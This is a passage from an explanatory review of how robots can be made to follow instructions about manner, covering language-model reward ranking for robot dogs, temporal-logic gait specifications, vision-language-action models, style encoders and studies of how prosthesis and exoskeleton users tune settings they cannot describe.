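Each letter pair, such as FL for front left, stands for a foot and equals 1 when that foot is on the ground. A perfect bound scores 0, and a trot in which the diagonal pairs strictly alternate scores 2. LAPP came closest to a bound, while Eureka synchronised only the rear feet. The trained policies also trotted and bounded on a real Go2. However, an engineer who can write this error formula can use it directly in the reward function, so bounding does not really need a language model's judgement.

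A backflip is a better case for the method because a good reward for one is hard to write. After preparation that included learning to jump and training with a lighter robot, LAPP's policy rotated the full 360 degrees in simulation. With the same preparation, policies trained on the engineers' reward or on Eureka's reached an average maximum rotation of about 50 degrees.

The detail LAPP can capture depends on which measurements the language model receives. For walking on flat ground, Jian and colleagues supplied the commanded speed, the body's velocity, rotation, height and orientation, and the foot contacts. Without joint angles, the model could not directly compare how stiffly two robots bent their knees, although a person watching would notice. Longer lists of measurements cost more and could confuse the model. LAPP also needs a new training run for every new instruction, just as training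 a separate policy for each gait does. Each run costs about $2.50 to $3 in language model fees.

The method also depends on the engineers' reward to teach the robot to walk in the first place. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, removed that reward and found that LAPP's rankings alone did not produce a useful policy. They blamed the single overall verdict, which forces the model to weigh speed against steadiness in one step. In MAPL the model (GPT-5-mini) instead ranks each pair three times, for how well the robot follows the commanded speed, how stable it is and how smoothly it moves. It answers each question several times and the majority decides. A network learns a separate score for each objective, and a weighted sum combines them:

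total = 1.5 × speed score + 1.0 × stability score + 0.1 × smoothness score

These are the weights for flat ground and gentle waves. On stairs and among obstacles, smoothness has a weight of 0.25. At each step, the policy's reward is the change in the total since the previous step.

Chen and colleagues measured how often the model's rankings agreed with an expert-written reward function on 100 pairs of trajectories. Random guesses would agree about half the time.

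| Way of asking | Overall | Speed | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one verdict | 63% | – | – | – |
| LAPP's prompt, one verdict | 68% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, three verdicts | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Separate prompts, majority vote (MAPL) | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

The overall figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues checked overall verdicts against the expert's full formula and separate verdicts against parts of it. The last two rows use the same reference, and they show that separate prompts with voting clearly improved the rankings for speed and stability. The separate prompts probably helped more than the voting, since a policy trained on single answers was nearly as good.

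MAPL trained its policies with 500 labelled pairs and no reward designed by engineers. On all four simulated terrains, they followed speed commands at least as well as policies trained on the expert's reward formula. In a separate test, MAPL scored nearly twice as high with all three objectives as with the best combination of two.

None of the three objectives is a gait or a style, which is a problem for the robot dog's owner. Chen and colleagues' stability prompt specifies a constant body height, little vertical motion and small, smooth rotations, which would count against many walks that people would call playful or nervous. A version for nervous walking would need prompts for the parts of nervousness and weights to balance them. Chen and colleagues set their weights by hand, and they knew from experience with robots that height, rotation and stumbling matter. A user who knows only that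 the dog looks too calm can't name the parts of nervousness or set the weights.

### What any translation of the words must lose

Suppose a far better language model replaced GPT-4 or GPT-5-mini, and that the template, grid or list of measurements had room for everything a user might want. The system could still give the wrong walk, because the user's intention reaches it only through the words:

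ω* → W → ω̂

Here ω* is the user's intended parameters, W is the instruction, and ω̂ is the setting that the system produces. Information theory gives a limit for any chain of this kind, called the data-processing inequality:

I(ω*; ω̂) ≤ I(ω*; W)

I(ω*; W) is the number of bits that the words carry about the intended parameters, and I(ω*; ω̂) is the number that the estimate carries. The program computes the estimate from the words, perhaps with some randomness unrelated to this user. The estimate therefore adds nothing about the user's intention once the words are known, so the two together carry exactly as much information about it as the words alone. Since the estimate by itself cannot carry more than the two together, it cannot carry more than the words.

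In the earlier count for the robot dog, at least about 11 of the 600 settings still fit even a generous description. If only 11 remained and all were equally likely, the best possible model would pick the right one about once in 11 attempts.

Usually they are not equally likely, and this is where a better model helps. Suppose that half of the people who ask for a nervous walk want 0.3 metres per second and the other half want 0.9. A poor model might choose 1.5, which suits nobody. A better one has learned what people usually mean and chooses 0.3, which suits half of them. It cannot do better than half, because both groups typed the same words. A model that minimises the average squared error would choose 0.6 and miss everyone by 0.3. In general, with any estimate based on W, the average squared error in a parameter is at least the variance that remains among people who gave the same instruction:

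E[(ω* − ω̂)²] ≥ E[Var(ω* | W)]

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.3² = 0.09. More training data, longer reasoning or a larger model cannot lower it.

The same limit applies to a model that ranks trajectories, although the amount of feedback can be misleading. Chen and colleagues' 500 pairs, each ranked on three objectives, give 1,500 rankings. If a user had made that many, a program could learn a great deal about the user's taste from them. But a language model produces its rankings from the instruction and from recordings of a policy that has had no other contact with the user. These rankings can help the robot learn to walk, but they contain no information about the user's intention beyond what was in the instruction.

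All of this assumes that the system has no other information about the user. A model has more information than W if it also has a record of which walks the same person liked last week, the user's tone of voice, or the user's answer to a question. The limit then applies to the words and the extra information together. The corrections in Yu and colleagues' system are a mild example. A user who watches the robot and says "lower" adds to the original instruction based on what they saw.

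The limit also matters only to the extent that people who use the same words want different gaits. If everyone pictured the same nervous walk, a single word would be enough and a good model could learn the rest. None of these studies measured how much users differ. The naming experiments suggest that some everyday words, such as "walk", cover a wide range of movements. "Nervously" covers a narrower range, though nobody knows by how much.

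### Specifying a gait exactly

An instruction can also carry everything that matters, if its writer knows what to put in it. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, wrote their instructions in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over a stretch of time. Its two main operators are G, for "always", and F, for "at some point". A limit on body pitch θ, for instance, is

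G(|θ| ≤ θ_max)

over a window of recent time steps. The formula also gives a score, which is the smallest margin within the window. With a limit of 0.2 radians, a robot whose pitch never exceeds 0.15 scores 0.05. If the pitch touches 0.25 even once, the score is −0.05. A smoothed combination of such scores then serves as the reward.

For a bound, Atasever and colleagues set minimum shares of time with no feet on the ground, with only the front pair down, and with only the hind pair down. They also required each of these pairs to land at least once in the window, and they capped the time spent on diagonal pairs so that a trot would not count as a bound. These conditions describe a sequence of events, so a reward based on a single moment cannot capture them. When they cut the window to one time step, the robot still matched the commanded speeds but no longer showed the intended gaits consistently.

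They trained one policy on a simulated Barkour, Google's robot dog, to use a walking trot at low speeds, a trot at medium speeds and a bound above 1.7 metres per second. For comparison, GPT-5.5 wrote a second set of logical conditions and ordinary reward code, the latter by the Text2Reward method. A run counted as a success if the robot's average speed was within 15 per cent of the commanded speed.

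| Commanded speed (m/s) | Logic written by experts | Logic written by GPT-5.5 | Text2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 1.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2.1 | 70% | 0% | 0% |

At the three highest speeds, a fall or another fault stopped every run with Text2Reward before the end. With GPT-5.5's logic, the robot stayed up but missed the target speed. Text2Reward matched the speed in every run at 1.3 and 1.6 metres per second but used the wrong gait, which the table does not show. Only the experts' logic gave the intended gait throughout. The researchers judged the gaits from videos, and all the runs were in simulation.

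The comparison does not isolate the effect of the logic. Text2Reward's code used only measurements from the current moment and had no examples of good walking, while the logical conditions had a time window and thresholds fitted to 50 recordings of specialised policies for each speed range. So even these experts stated only the form of the conditions and measured the numbers. Despite this precision, the robot managed between 0 and 90 per cent of the changes from a trot to a bound, depending on the window and the speeds.

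In principle, an expert who knows which conditions make a walk look nervous could write them in the same way. The follow-up, *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), tested how much of the expert's work a language model can do. GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 wrote conditions without numbers. A program then fitted the numbers to the recordings and discarded any condition that the recordings violated more than half the time. When the prompt prescribed a gait for each speed range, Qwen's conditions gave full success at every speed and a proper bound at the top speed, but the wrong gait at several lower speeds. GPT-5.5's conditions did better on the slower gaits, but with them the robot did not keep to the required speed from 1.9 metres per second upward. The human-written conditions were still the most consistent.

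Atasever and colleagues also tested a prompt that prescribed no gait. The policies trained with GPT-5.5's conditions and with Text2Reward's code now both succeeded at every speed and used little energy. But both used a gait resembling a bound even at 0.3 metres per second, where the legs moved rapidly and the body bounced up and down. These slow runs all counted as successes, and the researchers discovered the problem by looking at the robot.

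## Robot policies trained to follow instructions directly

SayTap, LAPP and similar systems keep the language model separate from the controller that moves the robot. A vision-language-action model (VLA) combines the two in a single policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions, with no reward function or grid of footfalls in between. A VLA could in principle learn what "gently" means from recordings of people working gently, without anyone defining the word. But the recordings rarely come with such words, and the VLAs that researchers have tested respond poorly to instructions about manner. Nearly all of this evidence comes from robot arms rather than robot dogs.

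### What the training labels leave out

Developers usually start with a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from large collections of images and text. They then train it on demonstrations, most of which are recordings of a person steering the robot through a task. As Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe the usual method, each training example combines the robot's observations, the actions that followed and a short instruction from a human annotator, such as "clean up the kitchen". Training adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

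maximise E[log π(a_t, …, a_{t+H} | o, ℓ)]

Here o stands for the recent camera images and joint positions, ℓ is the instruction, and the a's are a short sequence of actions starting at time t.

The formula has no term for manner, so the network can learn manner only from the recordings. Suppose half of the people who demonstrated wiping pressed with 4 newtons and half with 12, and every recording has the label "wipe the table". At the start of a wipe, nothing in the images or the label indicates which force comes next. A network that outputs one value and minimises squared error would press with 8 newtons, which nobody demonstrated. Many newer VLAs learn a range of possible actions and draw one at random, so they might press with 4 newtons in one run and 12 in the next. In both cases, the user's words do not affect the force. Ai and colleagues warn that simple training on such varied recordings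 produces a model that averages the different ways of doing a task and performs poorly.

According to *TempoVLA* (2026), a trained VLA also inherits its speed from the demonstrations, whichever method it uses to produce actions. The original instructions in public datasets are short, averaging 9.3 words in the 47,159 recordings that Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) selected from ten such datasets for *FineVLA*. An instruction like "pick up the cup" does not specify which arm to use or where to grip. It also stays the same for the whole recording while the images change, an imbalance that *LA4VLA* (2026) identifies as a weakness of joint training on images and language.

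Ai and colleagues added some of the missing information by labeling each recording with its length (rounded to the nearest 500 time steps), a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. After training, an operator can ask for a fast, high-quality run without mistakes. This makes speed adjustable, but the quality score reflects the annotators' idea of a good performance, which a particular user may not share.

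### A policy that can do without the instruction

A VLA can complete many tasks without using the instruction. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on images alone and tested it on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. Its average success rate was 44.6 per cent, compared with 47.8 per cent for a version with instructions.

A second experiment suggests that this result is due to the training data rather than to VLAs being unable to make much use of language. Lian and colleagues trained the same kind of model, again with and without instructions, on LIBERO, a benchmark with four sets of simulated tasks.

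| LIBERO task set | Success, images only | Success, images and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three sets, each scene has only one task, so a model can infer the task from the image. In the Goal set, several tasks share a scene. A bowl might go in the drawer or on the stove, for example, and only the instruction specifies which. The images-only model did about as well as a policy that picked one of the set's ten tasks at random, while the model given instructions succeeded almost every time. A VLA can therefore learn to use language when the training data require it.

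Lian and colleagues express this as a limit on what the training data can teach:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share beyond what the images v already provide. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction once the images are known. If images of a cabinet always come with the instruction "open the cabinet", the right side is zero, and the network gains nothing from the words. If ten tasks are equally likely in the same scene, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

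The same reasoning applies to how a robot performs a task. If no label in a dataset mentions force, a network cannot learn from the labels to connect words with force, even if the force varies widely between recordings.

Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, trains the network to predict actions both with and without the instruction, and rewards it for actions from which the instruction can be inferred. On four tasks in another simulator, the average success rate rose from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent. The method partly fixes the problem for instructions about what to do, because it makes the model rely less on the scene to identify the task. It cannot teach the model different ways of doing a task if the training labels don't distinguish them.

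### Corrections that do not help

In October 2026 Park and colleagues published a test of five VLAs on how-level instructions. LangForce and InstructVLA were designed to strengthen instruction following, while π0, InternVLA-M1 and QwenGR00T are general models. All five controlled a simulated arm in four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate.

The first part of the test used failed runs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received a video and a timeline of events for each failure and wrote a short correction, such as to move the gripper further right before closing it. Park and colleagues then repeated the run from the same starting point in three ways: with a new random seed and no correction, with the correction added to the task instruction, and with a reversed correction added, in which right became left.

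In the second part, a vision-language model checked on the robot every eight steps. In one version it issued a correction only when it detected a failure, and in the other it gave a new instruction at every check.

| Model | Failures recovered: retry | Failures recovered: correction | Failures recovered: reversed correction | Success: no guidance | Success: corrections after failures | Success: constant guidance |
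|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 36.1% | 17.3% | 11.3% | 70.8% | 72.9% | 58.0% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 26.1% | 13.0% | 18.3% | 72.2% | 70.5% | 58.0% |
| QwenGR00T | 22.5% | 8.5% | 7.0% | 65.3% | 61.1% | 53.5% |
| InstructVLA | 11.9% | 7.1% | 4.3% | 52.1% | 49.7% | 34.7% |
| LangForce | 9.5% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 73.6% | 73.3% | 56.9% |

Every model did better when retrying without a correction than with one, and none did clearly better with a correction than with the opposite correction. Corrections during the task changed success rates by only a few points, mostly downwards, and constant guidance lowered them by 12 to 17 points.

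The extra text was not itself the problem. When Park and colleagues added a neutral sentence asking the robot to follow the task instruction and succeed, it recovered 19.7 per cent of the failures across the five models, compared with 10.2 per cent for corrections and 20.9 per cent for retries. The corrections were also mostly right. In a manual check of 50 failures, 44 corrections identified the cause and all 50 could be carried out. Nobody ran a similar check on the guidance given during the task, so bad advice may explain some of the harm from that guidance.

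Park and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly a network draws on each part of its input. On average, a word of the correction received between 0.41 (InstructVLA) and 1.03 (LangForce) times as much weight as a word of the task instruction. Corrections did not clearly outperform reversed corrections in either model, so too little attention to the correction does not seem to explain the failure. Attention weights are indirect evidence, however, because they do not show how the words affect the robot's actions.

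The corrections were mostly about direction, position and timing, which are easy to track on camera. The tests did not include instructions to work gently or nervously. A model that cannot act on "further to the right" seems unlikely to follow subtler instructions, but Park and colleagues did not show this.

### Putting more words in the labels

Park and colleagues suspected the cause was that each training recording had only a single instruction. To test this, they divided 43,771 recordings into segments and had a language model write a sentence describing the movement in each, such as moving down over a spoon until the gripper is at the right height. They retrained the five models with these sentences and trained control versions with only the original instructions.

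The retrained models responded to directions. In 84 per cent of the runs Park and colleagues compared, the arm went further in the requested direction with a correction than with its opposite. The figure for the controls was 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The median difference was 1.74 centimetres, compared with 0.15 for the controls. Since the recordings were the same, the new sentences must have caused the improvement, but the experiment does not separate the effect of more frequent labels from that of more detailed ones.

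This new ability did not extend far beyond the wording of the labels. Park and colleagues built a further test, SIMPLER-IN, in which only the instruction contains the information needed to do the task properly. In one task, a barrier that is invisible to the camera blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction specifies the open side. In every successful run, the arm still went over the barrier. In two other tasks, the instruction specified which end of the carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to put a spoon on, and the retrained models did so no more often than chance. About 84 per cent of the new sentences mentioned a direction of movement, but very few mentioned parts of objects or which side to approach them from.

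Hu and colleagues used much longer labels. A vision-language model drafted a description of each of their 47,159 recordings, and people corrected each draft against the video. The descriptions average 96.8 words and cover ten aspects of the action, including which arm moves, how it approaches the object, where it makes contact and what path it takes.

Hu and colleagues then trained policies on different mixtures of long and short labels. On a real two-armed robot, a policy trained on an even mixture scored 62.7 out of 100, compared with 49.9 for only short labels and 54.4 for only long ones. They suggest that the long labels teach the model how to carry out a task, while the short ones keep it used to the way people normally phrase requests. Scores rose from 60 to 78 on tasks that required a particular direction of approach, and from 60 to 64 on tasks that required a particular arm. The score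 was still only 10 when the instruction was to use the left hand with the bowl on the right, a combination missing from the training data.

The ten aspects do not include force or speed. Hu and colleagues also grouped similar recordings and kept only representatives, because many near-duplicates differed in little more than speed. This saves annotators' time but discards the variation that a model would need to learn "a little slower". Long labels can add details that an annotator can describe from a video, but they are less likely to help with the difference between a firm grip and a gentle one, which may look the same on camera.

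### Connecting words to movement

*TempoBridge* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that a VLA's internal representations of two words can differ even when its movements do not. The study used π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.7. With instructions such as "quickly pick up the object, then slowly place it", the part that should have been faster was faster in only 52.6 per cent of successful runs, which is about chance level. But a simple program could tell "quickly" from "slowly" using the network's internal representations.

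TempoBridge uses this difference without retraining the VLA. Lee and colleagues averaged the representations of each word over 30 instructions. When a new instruction arrives, the program compares its words with the two averages and classifies them as fast, slow or neither. It then multiplies the VLA's movement commands by 1.3 for fast or 0.7 for slow. A small additional network determines when to switch from one part of the task to the next. The share of successful runs with the right order of speeds rose to 89.7 per cent, and the robot completed about as many tasks as before.

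The method recognised "rapidly" and "swiftly" 98.3 per cent of the time, although neither word appeared in the 30 instructions. It classified "carefully" as slow only 57.9 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues count the rest as errors, but "carefully" means more than "slowly", and a program that only scales movement commands could not make the robot grip more lightly even if it recognised the word every time. TempoBridge lets instructions make the robot move faster or slower, but its developers fixed by how much. "Slightly slower" and "as slowly as you can" would both produce a factor of 0.7 if the program classified them as slow.

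A VLA can also lose distinctions in how a movement is performed when it converts movements into tokens. Many VLAs output actions as a sequence of discrete tokens, which a separate program called a tokenizer translates to and from movements. Developers usually train tokenizers to reproduce recorded movements with little numerical error, without regard to which differences matter in language.

In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) measured how much information movements carry about 17 verbs, taken from the instructions for 27,271 recordings. Pictures of the scene before and after an action carried most of the information about the verb, but the movement added an estimated 0.059 bits that the pictures lacked. Much of this came from verbs such as "move" and "put", which can leave a scene looking much the same. The three standard kinds of tokenizer all lost some of the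 verb information in the movement, and generally lost more as they compressed the movement further.

Li and colleagues' tokenizer, SALT, is also trained so that a frozen language model can reconstruct the instruction from its codes. This pushes the tokenizer to give different codes to movements that people describe differently. One code was used almost only for "flip". On four simulated tasks, a VLA with SALT succeeded in 71.9 per cent of runs, compared with 42.7 per cent for an otherwise identical tokenizer without this training goal and 31.2 per cent for FAST, a widely used alternative.

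Changing only the codes produced this large improvement, but the tasks specified only what to do, such as putting a spoon on a towel, and not how to do it. The model was also small, and Li and colleagues did not test it on a real robot. SALT can preserve a distinction between movements if the instructions in the training data express it. If every instruction reads "put the cup down", nothing in the instructions trains SALT to preserve the difference between a soft landing and a hard one.

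### A style between two extremes

The instruction "a bit more firmly" is harder to follow than "quickly" because the right force depends on how hard the robot pressed before. In *TacStyle*, Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) designed a system for such requests. It represents the whole range of styles as a single number, z, which a language model chooses.

They tested it on two tasks. In simulation, an arm wiped a table with a cloth, and the arm's height determined the pressure. They recorded 30 demonstrations at five heights. In the second task, a real arm and a person folded a T-shirt together, in styles ranging from loose, with the cloth sagging, to tight, with the cloth stretched. They recorded 15 demonstrations at three levels of tightness.

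During training, a style encoder network maps each demonstration τ to a value of z. A policy π(a | s, z) then has to reproduce the demonstrated actions from the robot's state s and z. Since a loose fold and a tight fold require different actions in similar states, the policy can only reproduce both accurately if z carries information about the style.

Imitation alone does not put the styles in a sensible order, however. The encoder could place a moderate fold right beside a tight one, and the policy could still learn to tell them apart. Robledo and colleagues therefore added a second loss:

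L_prop = E[(|z_i − z_j| − β d(τ_i, τ_j))²]

Here d is the average distance between the robot's states at matching moments of two demonstrations, and β is a learned scaling factor. The loss is zero when distances in z are proportional to differences in behaviour.

Suppose a moderate fold differs by 2 units from both a loose fold and a tight one, the loose and tight folds differ by 4, and β is 0.25. Then z values of 0, 0.5 and 1 for the loose, moderate and tight folds give no loss. If the encoder placed the moderate fold at 0.9 instead, its distances from the other two would each be off by 0.4, and each pair would add 0.16 to the loss. Setting β to 0 and giving every demonstration the same z would also bring this loss to zero, but the policy could not then tell the styles apart and would imitate them badly. Training minimises the sum of the two losses, with a weight on the second.

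The developers only have to describe the two extremes, such as "fold the cloth very loosely" and "fold the cloth firmly". After training, GPT-4o mini receives these descriptions, the range and current value of z, and the user's request. It returns a new value of z, which the policy receives instead of the text of the request.

In both tasks, TacStyle came closer to the target styles than policies that took language directly and had labels for only the two extremes. Policies that took language directly did about as well as TacStyle when they had labels for every style in the training data. Without the second loss, TacStyle still did well at wiping but was much less accurate at folding, where the styles differ in more complicated ways.

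In another test, Robledo and colleagues started with the tightest fold and asked the robot five times to fold "a bit more loosely than before". TacStyle's folds became steadily looser. A language-conditioned policy trained with labels for all three levels of tightness soon settled on one tightness. It settled on much the same tightness when the researchers started with the loosest fold and asked for tighter ones.

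This comparison was partly unfair, because the policy received identical words each time and had no record of the previous fold. Robledo and colleagues therefore tested a version whose prompt described the previous style, and it also got stuck. In the policy's language representations, requests for "more tightly" and "more loosely" were close together and showed no consistent direction from loose to tight.

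TacStyle lets users specify degrees between coarse labels, but only along one axis. Its demonstrations varied mainly in one respect, so the encoder could learn little else. A user who wants the robot to wipe "firmly but slowly" would need at least two numbers, and the robot dog in Clark and colleagues' work has five. The developers also decided how much "a bit" means. They prompt the language model to move z by 10 to 20 per cent of its range for a small change and 30 to 40 per cent for a large one. Starting from the tight end, five requests for a small change, at 15 per cent each, would take z from 1 to 0.25, even if the user wanted smaller steps.

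A second copy of GPT-4o mini, given extra information about the task, wrote the requests for each target style, and no users took part in the experiments. People may make vaguer requests, and they may not know that tightness is what they want to change.

The user with the robot dog can say only that the walk should be more nervous. "Slower" would be enough for TempoBridge and "looser" for TacStyle, but none of the repairs helps someone who can't put the difference into words. Developers could record nervous walks, label them and train a VLA on them, but the robot would then learn what the annotators considered nervous, which may not be what the user means.

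Ai and colleagues recognise that some details are hard to put into words, such as how a neatly folded T-shirt should look. Their model can also accept pictures of the desired result. At run time, however, another model generates these pictures from the instruction and the current scene, so they cannot add anything about the user's intention that the instruction left out. The user could supply a picture instead, but a still image does not show how quickly a dog steps.

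## Objectives a person can recognise but not state

A program can treat the words "walk nervously" as evidence about the gait parameters the user intends, ω*, even though the words do not define a gait. It considers several possible settings and gives each a probability instead of committing to one.

### The instruction as evidence

Bayes' rule supplies the probabilities:

P(ω* | words) ∝ P(words | ω*) P(ω*)

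P(ω*) is the prior, the probability the program assigns to ω* as the intended parameter setting before the user gives any feedback or instruction. P(words | ω*) is the likelihood, the chance that a person who wants the setting ω* would use these words. The program multiplies the two for each setting, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a robot dog has only two settings, a slow trot and a pace with quick steps. 80 per cent of owners want the trot, and 10 per cent of those would ask for it by saying "walk nervously". Of the owners who want the pace, 40 per cent would use the same words.

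| Setting | Prior | Chance of these words | Product | Probability after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trot | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Quick pace | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.5 |

The words were informative, because they raised the probability of a quick pace from 20 to 50 per cent. But a program that simply translated "nervously" as "quick pace" would still be wrong half the time, and it would have no record of the uncertainty. A program that keeps the probabilities can show the owner both walks and estimate how much the words leave undecided.

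That estimate depends on the likelihoods, and nobody has measured how often people who want a particular gait would call it nervous. If only 5 per cent of the people who want the pace would call it nervous, the correct probability for the pace is 11 per cent rather than 50.

The idea that a request is only evidence of what a person wants comes from work on engineers. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that this is true even of a reward function written by an expert. In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She has grass and dirt in mind and does not think to mention lava. When the robot later comes across lava, it drives straight into it because nothing in the reward function penalises this.

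Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is likely to write a formula to the extent that it produces behaviour she would truly like in the world she was thinking of:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w*ᵀφ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote down, w* is the set she intended, and M̃ is the world she had in mind. ξ is the path the robot takes through M̃ when it follows w̃, and φ(ξ) records features of that path, such as how much grass, dirt and lava it crosses. The number β measures how good a designer Alice is. In one of the approximations, the program works out how the robot would behave in M̃ under Alice's formula, then treats this behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times.

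Alice might have intended a weight of 0 on lava or a weight of −100. No path through M̃ crosses lava, so either weight is multiplied by zero and both intentions explain her formula equally well. Their relative probability therefore stays the same as in the prior. A robot that allows for both possibilities and plans cautiously will go around the lava. In simulated worlds of this kind, the method did substantially better than taking the reward literally.

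An owner who says "slower" while the robot dog crosses the kitchen has likewise given no evidence about how it should climb stairs. The owner has not mentioned pitch either, but that omission might be evidence of what the owner wants, because the owner could see the dog's pitch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret everyday speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, since the speaker could easily have said "all".

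Inferring approval from silence is risky with a robot dog. An owner's silence about the dog's pitch suggests approval only if the owner could have noticed the pitch and had a way to mention it. A program that treats all silence as approval will go wrong with the people who most need help, because they lack the words to object.

The method also assumes that Alice knows the true reward, at least implicitly. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, describes the true reward as something the designer "knows implicitly". This assumption is harmless for lava, since Alice would say at once that the robot should avoid it, but for nervous walking it is a psychological claim that may be false.

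### Why the words run out

Someone who can say only "more nervous" may be in one of several positions, and what helps in one can be useless in another.

Some owners know what they want but leave part of it out, such as wanting the dog to keep off the rug but not thinking to say so. It is enough to ask them, or to use a program that considers what they had in mind when they gave the instruction, as in the lava example.

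Some people recognise the right walk when they see or feel it but cannot name what makes it right. Shepherd and Rouse (2020), in *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists*, give an example from the fitting of artificial feet. Few patients would ask for less dorsiflexion stiffness, the ankle's resistance as the shin tips forward over the foot. But a patient may complain of "walking uphill", and the prosthetist fitting the foot can work out what to adjust. Without an expert to interpret the complaint, the person can try different settings and keep the one that feels right.

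An owner may also not have a target yet. Somebody who has never seen a robot dog bound probably has no opinion about how it should bound, and forms one while watching. In that case there is no ω* to discover, at least for that part of the gait. The owner needs to see a wide range of walks first, and the program should treat early answers as provisional.

Finally, the owner may be unable to tell two walks apart. More feedback won't help, but the choice also matters little to the owner. The program can stop collecting feedback and pick the walk that uses less battery.

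One person can be in all of these positions at once, with a definite speed in mind, a feeling about posture, no view on bounding and no ability to see the duty factor. An observer would find the positions hard to tell apart, because a person could say "more nervous" in any of them.

Repeated choices can distinguish some of these cases. A person with a target they cannot name should return to roughly the same setting from different starting points, without seeing the numbers. Someone who has no target, or who can't feel the difference between settings, should end up at a different setting each time. A separate test of what they can tell apart would show which of the two explains the variation. Researchers have run experiments like this mainly on people who wear the robot.

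### Whether people return to the same setting

In *Amputee perception of prosthetic ankle stiffness during locomotion* (2018), Shepherd, Azocar and colleagues gave eight people with below-knee amputations an artificial foot whose ankle stiffness could change between steps. The wearers walked on a treadmill and turned a dial until the foot felt most comfortable. The dial had no fixed reference point, so they could not aim for a remembered position. After each choice, the researchers raised or lowered the stiffness by 25 per cent and the wearer began again, until the wearer had made five choices.

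On average, the standard deviation of a wearer's five choices was 14.2 per cent of their mean. Preferences varied about twice as much between wearers, by around 30 per cent, even after allowing for body weight. So each wearer tended to return to their own region, without ever having to describe it. However, the restarts were fairly close to the previous choice, which may have made the wearers look more consistent than they were.

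In a second test, the wearers felt two stiffnesses one after the other and judged whether the ankle had become stiffer. On average, they needed a change of 7.7 per cent to get this right three times out of four, though individuals ranged from 3.7 to 13.6 per cent. Wearers who could feel smaller changes also chose more consistently, so some of the scatter in their choices probably came from settings that felt the same to them. This cannot easily explain all of the scatter, because the choices varied by nearly twice the smallest change the wearers could reliably notice. Perhaps they noticed some differences without minding them, or perhaps comparing a step with a remembered ideal is harder than comparing it with another step a few seconds earlier.

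*Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* (Clites, Shepherd and colleagues, 2021) examined what wearers were looking for. Seven wearers used a similar dial to choose a stiffness at three walking speeds, and the researchers then measured how they walked at stiffnesses up to 30 per cent above and below their choices. Heavier people did not prefer stiffer ankles, although manufacturers recommend prosthetic feet partly by weight. Energy use hardly changed with stiffness.

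Of 25 measurements of movement, only the symmetry between the artificial and natural ankles was at its best near the preferred stiffness. The two ankles moved most alike at a stiffness about 7 per cent away from the wearer's choice. An untrained observer would struggle to see these changes, and the researchers had asked for a preferred stiffness, not for symmetry. The wearers may have been using an objective they could not have stated. But the analysis was exploratory and included seven people, so the symmetry could also be a side effect of something else they liked.

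Six of the seven also wanted a softer ankle at their usual treadmill speed than when they walked faster or slower, so no single stiffness counts as ω* for them. A user of a robot dog might similarly want one pitch for a slow walk and another for a run.

The robot dog has five parameters to set, and one dial controls only one of them. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 11 people who had never used an exoskeleton to set four timings on a motorised hip exoskeleton. The timings determined when in each stride the device changed the direction of its push on the thighs, and when it pushed hardest in each direction. Participants adjusted them with a thumbstick while walking on a treadmill, and stopped when they felt they had found their preferred setting.

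Participants were told to look for an exoskeleton setting that reduced the effort of walking. They took 10.9 minutes on average, and nobody needed more than 16.2. The median participant tried about 30 settings, although one tried 111. Their final choices varied widely, and one of the timings differed between participants by as much as 22.5 per cent of a stride. With their chosen settings, they used 16.6 per cent less energy than when the exoskeleton's motors provided no assistance.

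These people found settings that suited them without having to explain what they were looking for. Each person tuned the exoskeleton only once, so it is unknown whether they would have found the same settings again. They all started from the same setting, and a monitor showed them the shape of the assistance as they changed it. In 97.5 per cent of cases they changed one timing at a time, and some people explored a timing in only one direction.

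Schäfer and colleagues then shifted each person's timings, one at a time, by up to 8 per cent of a stride and found no significant change in the energy saved. A wide range of timings may therefore have saved about as much energy as the chosen ones. An earlier experiment by Ingraham, Remy and Rouse, which Schäfer and colleagues summarise, provides better evidence of repeatability. Its participants tuned the size and timing of an ankle exoskeleton's push without knowing the values, and reliably identified their preferred setting.

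Comfort ratings were much less repeatable in an experiment by El Husaini, Maberry and Martin (2023), reported in *Validation of a modified visual analogue scale to measure user-perceived comfort*. Fourteen people walked in ankle exoskeletons at about ten settings, for three minutes each, and then repeated the series. After each walk they marked their comfort on a 100-millimetre line that also showed their previous mark.

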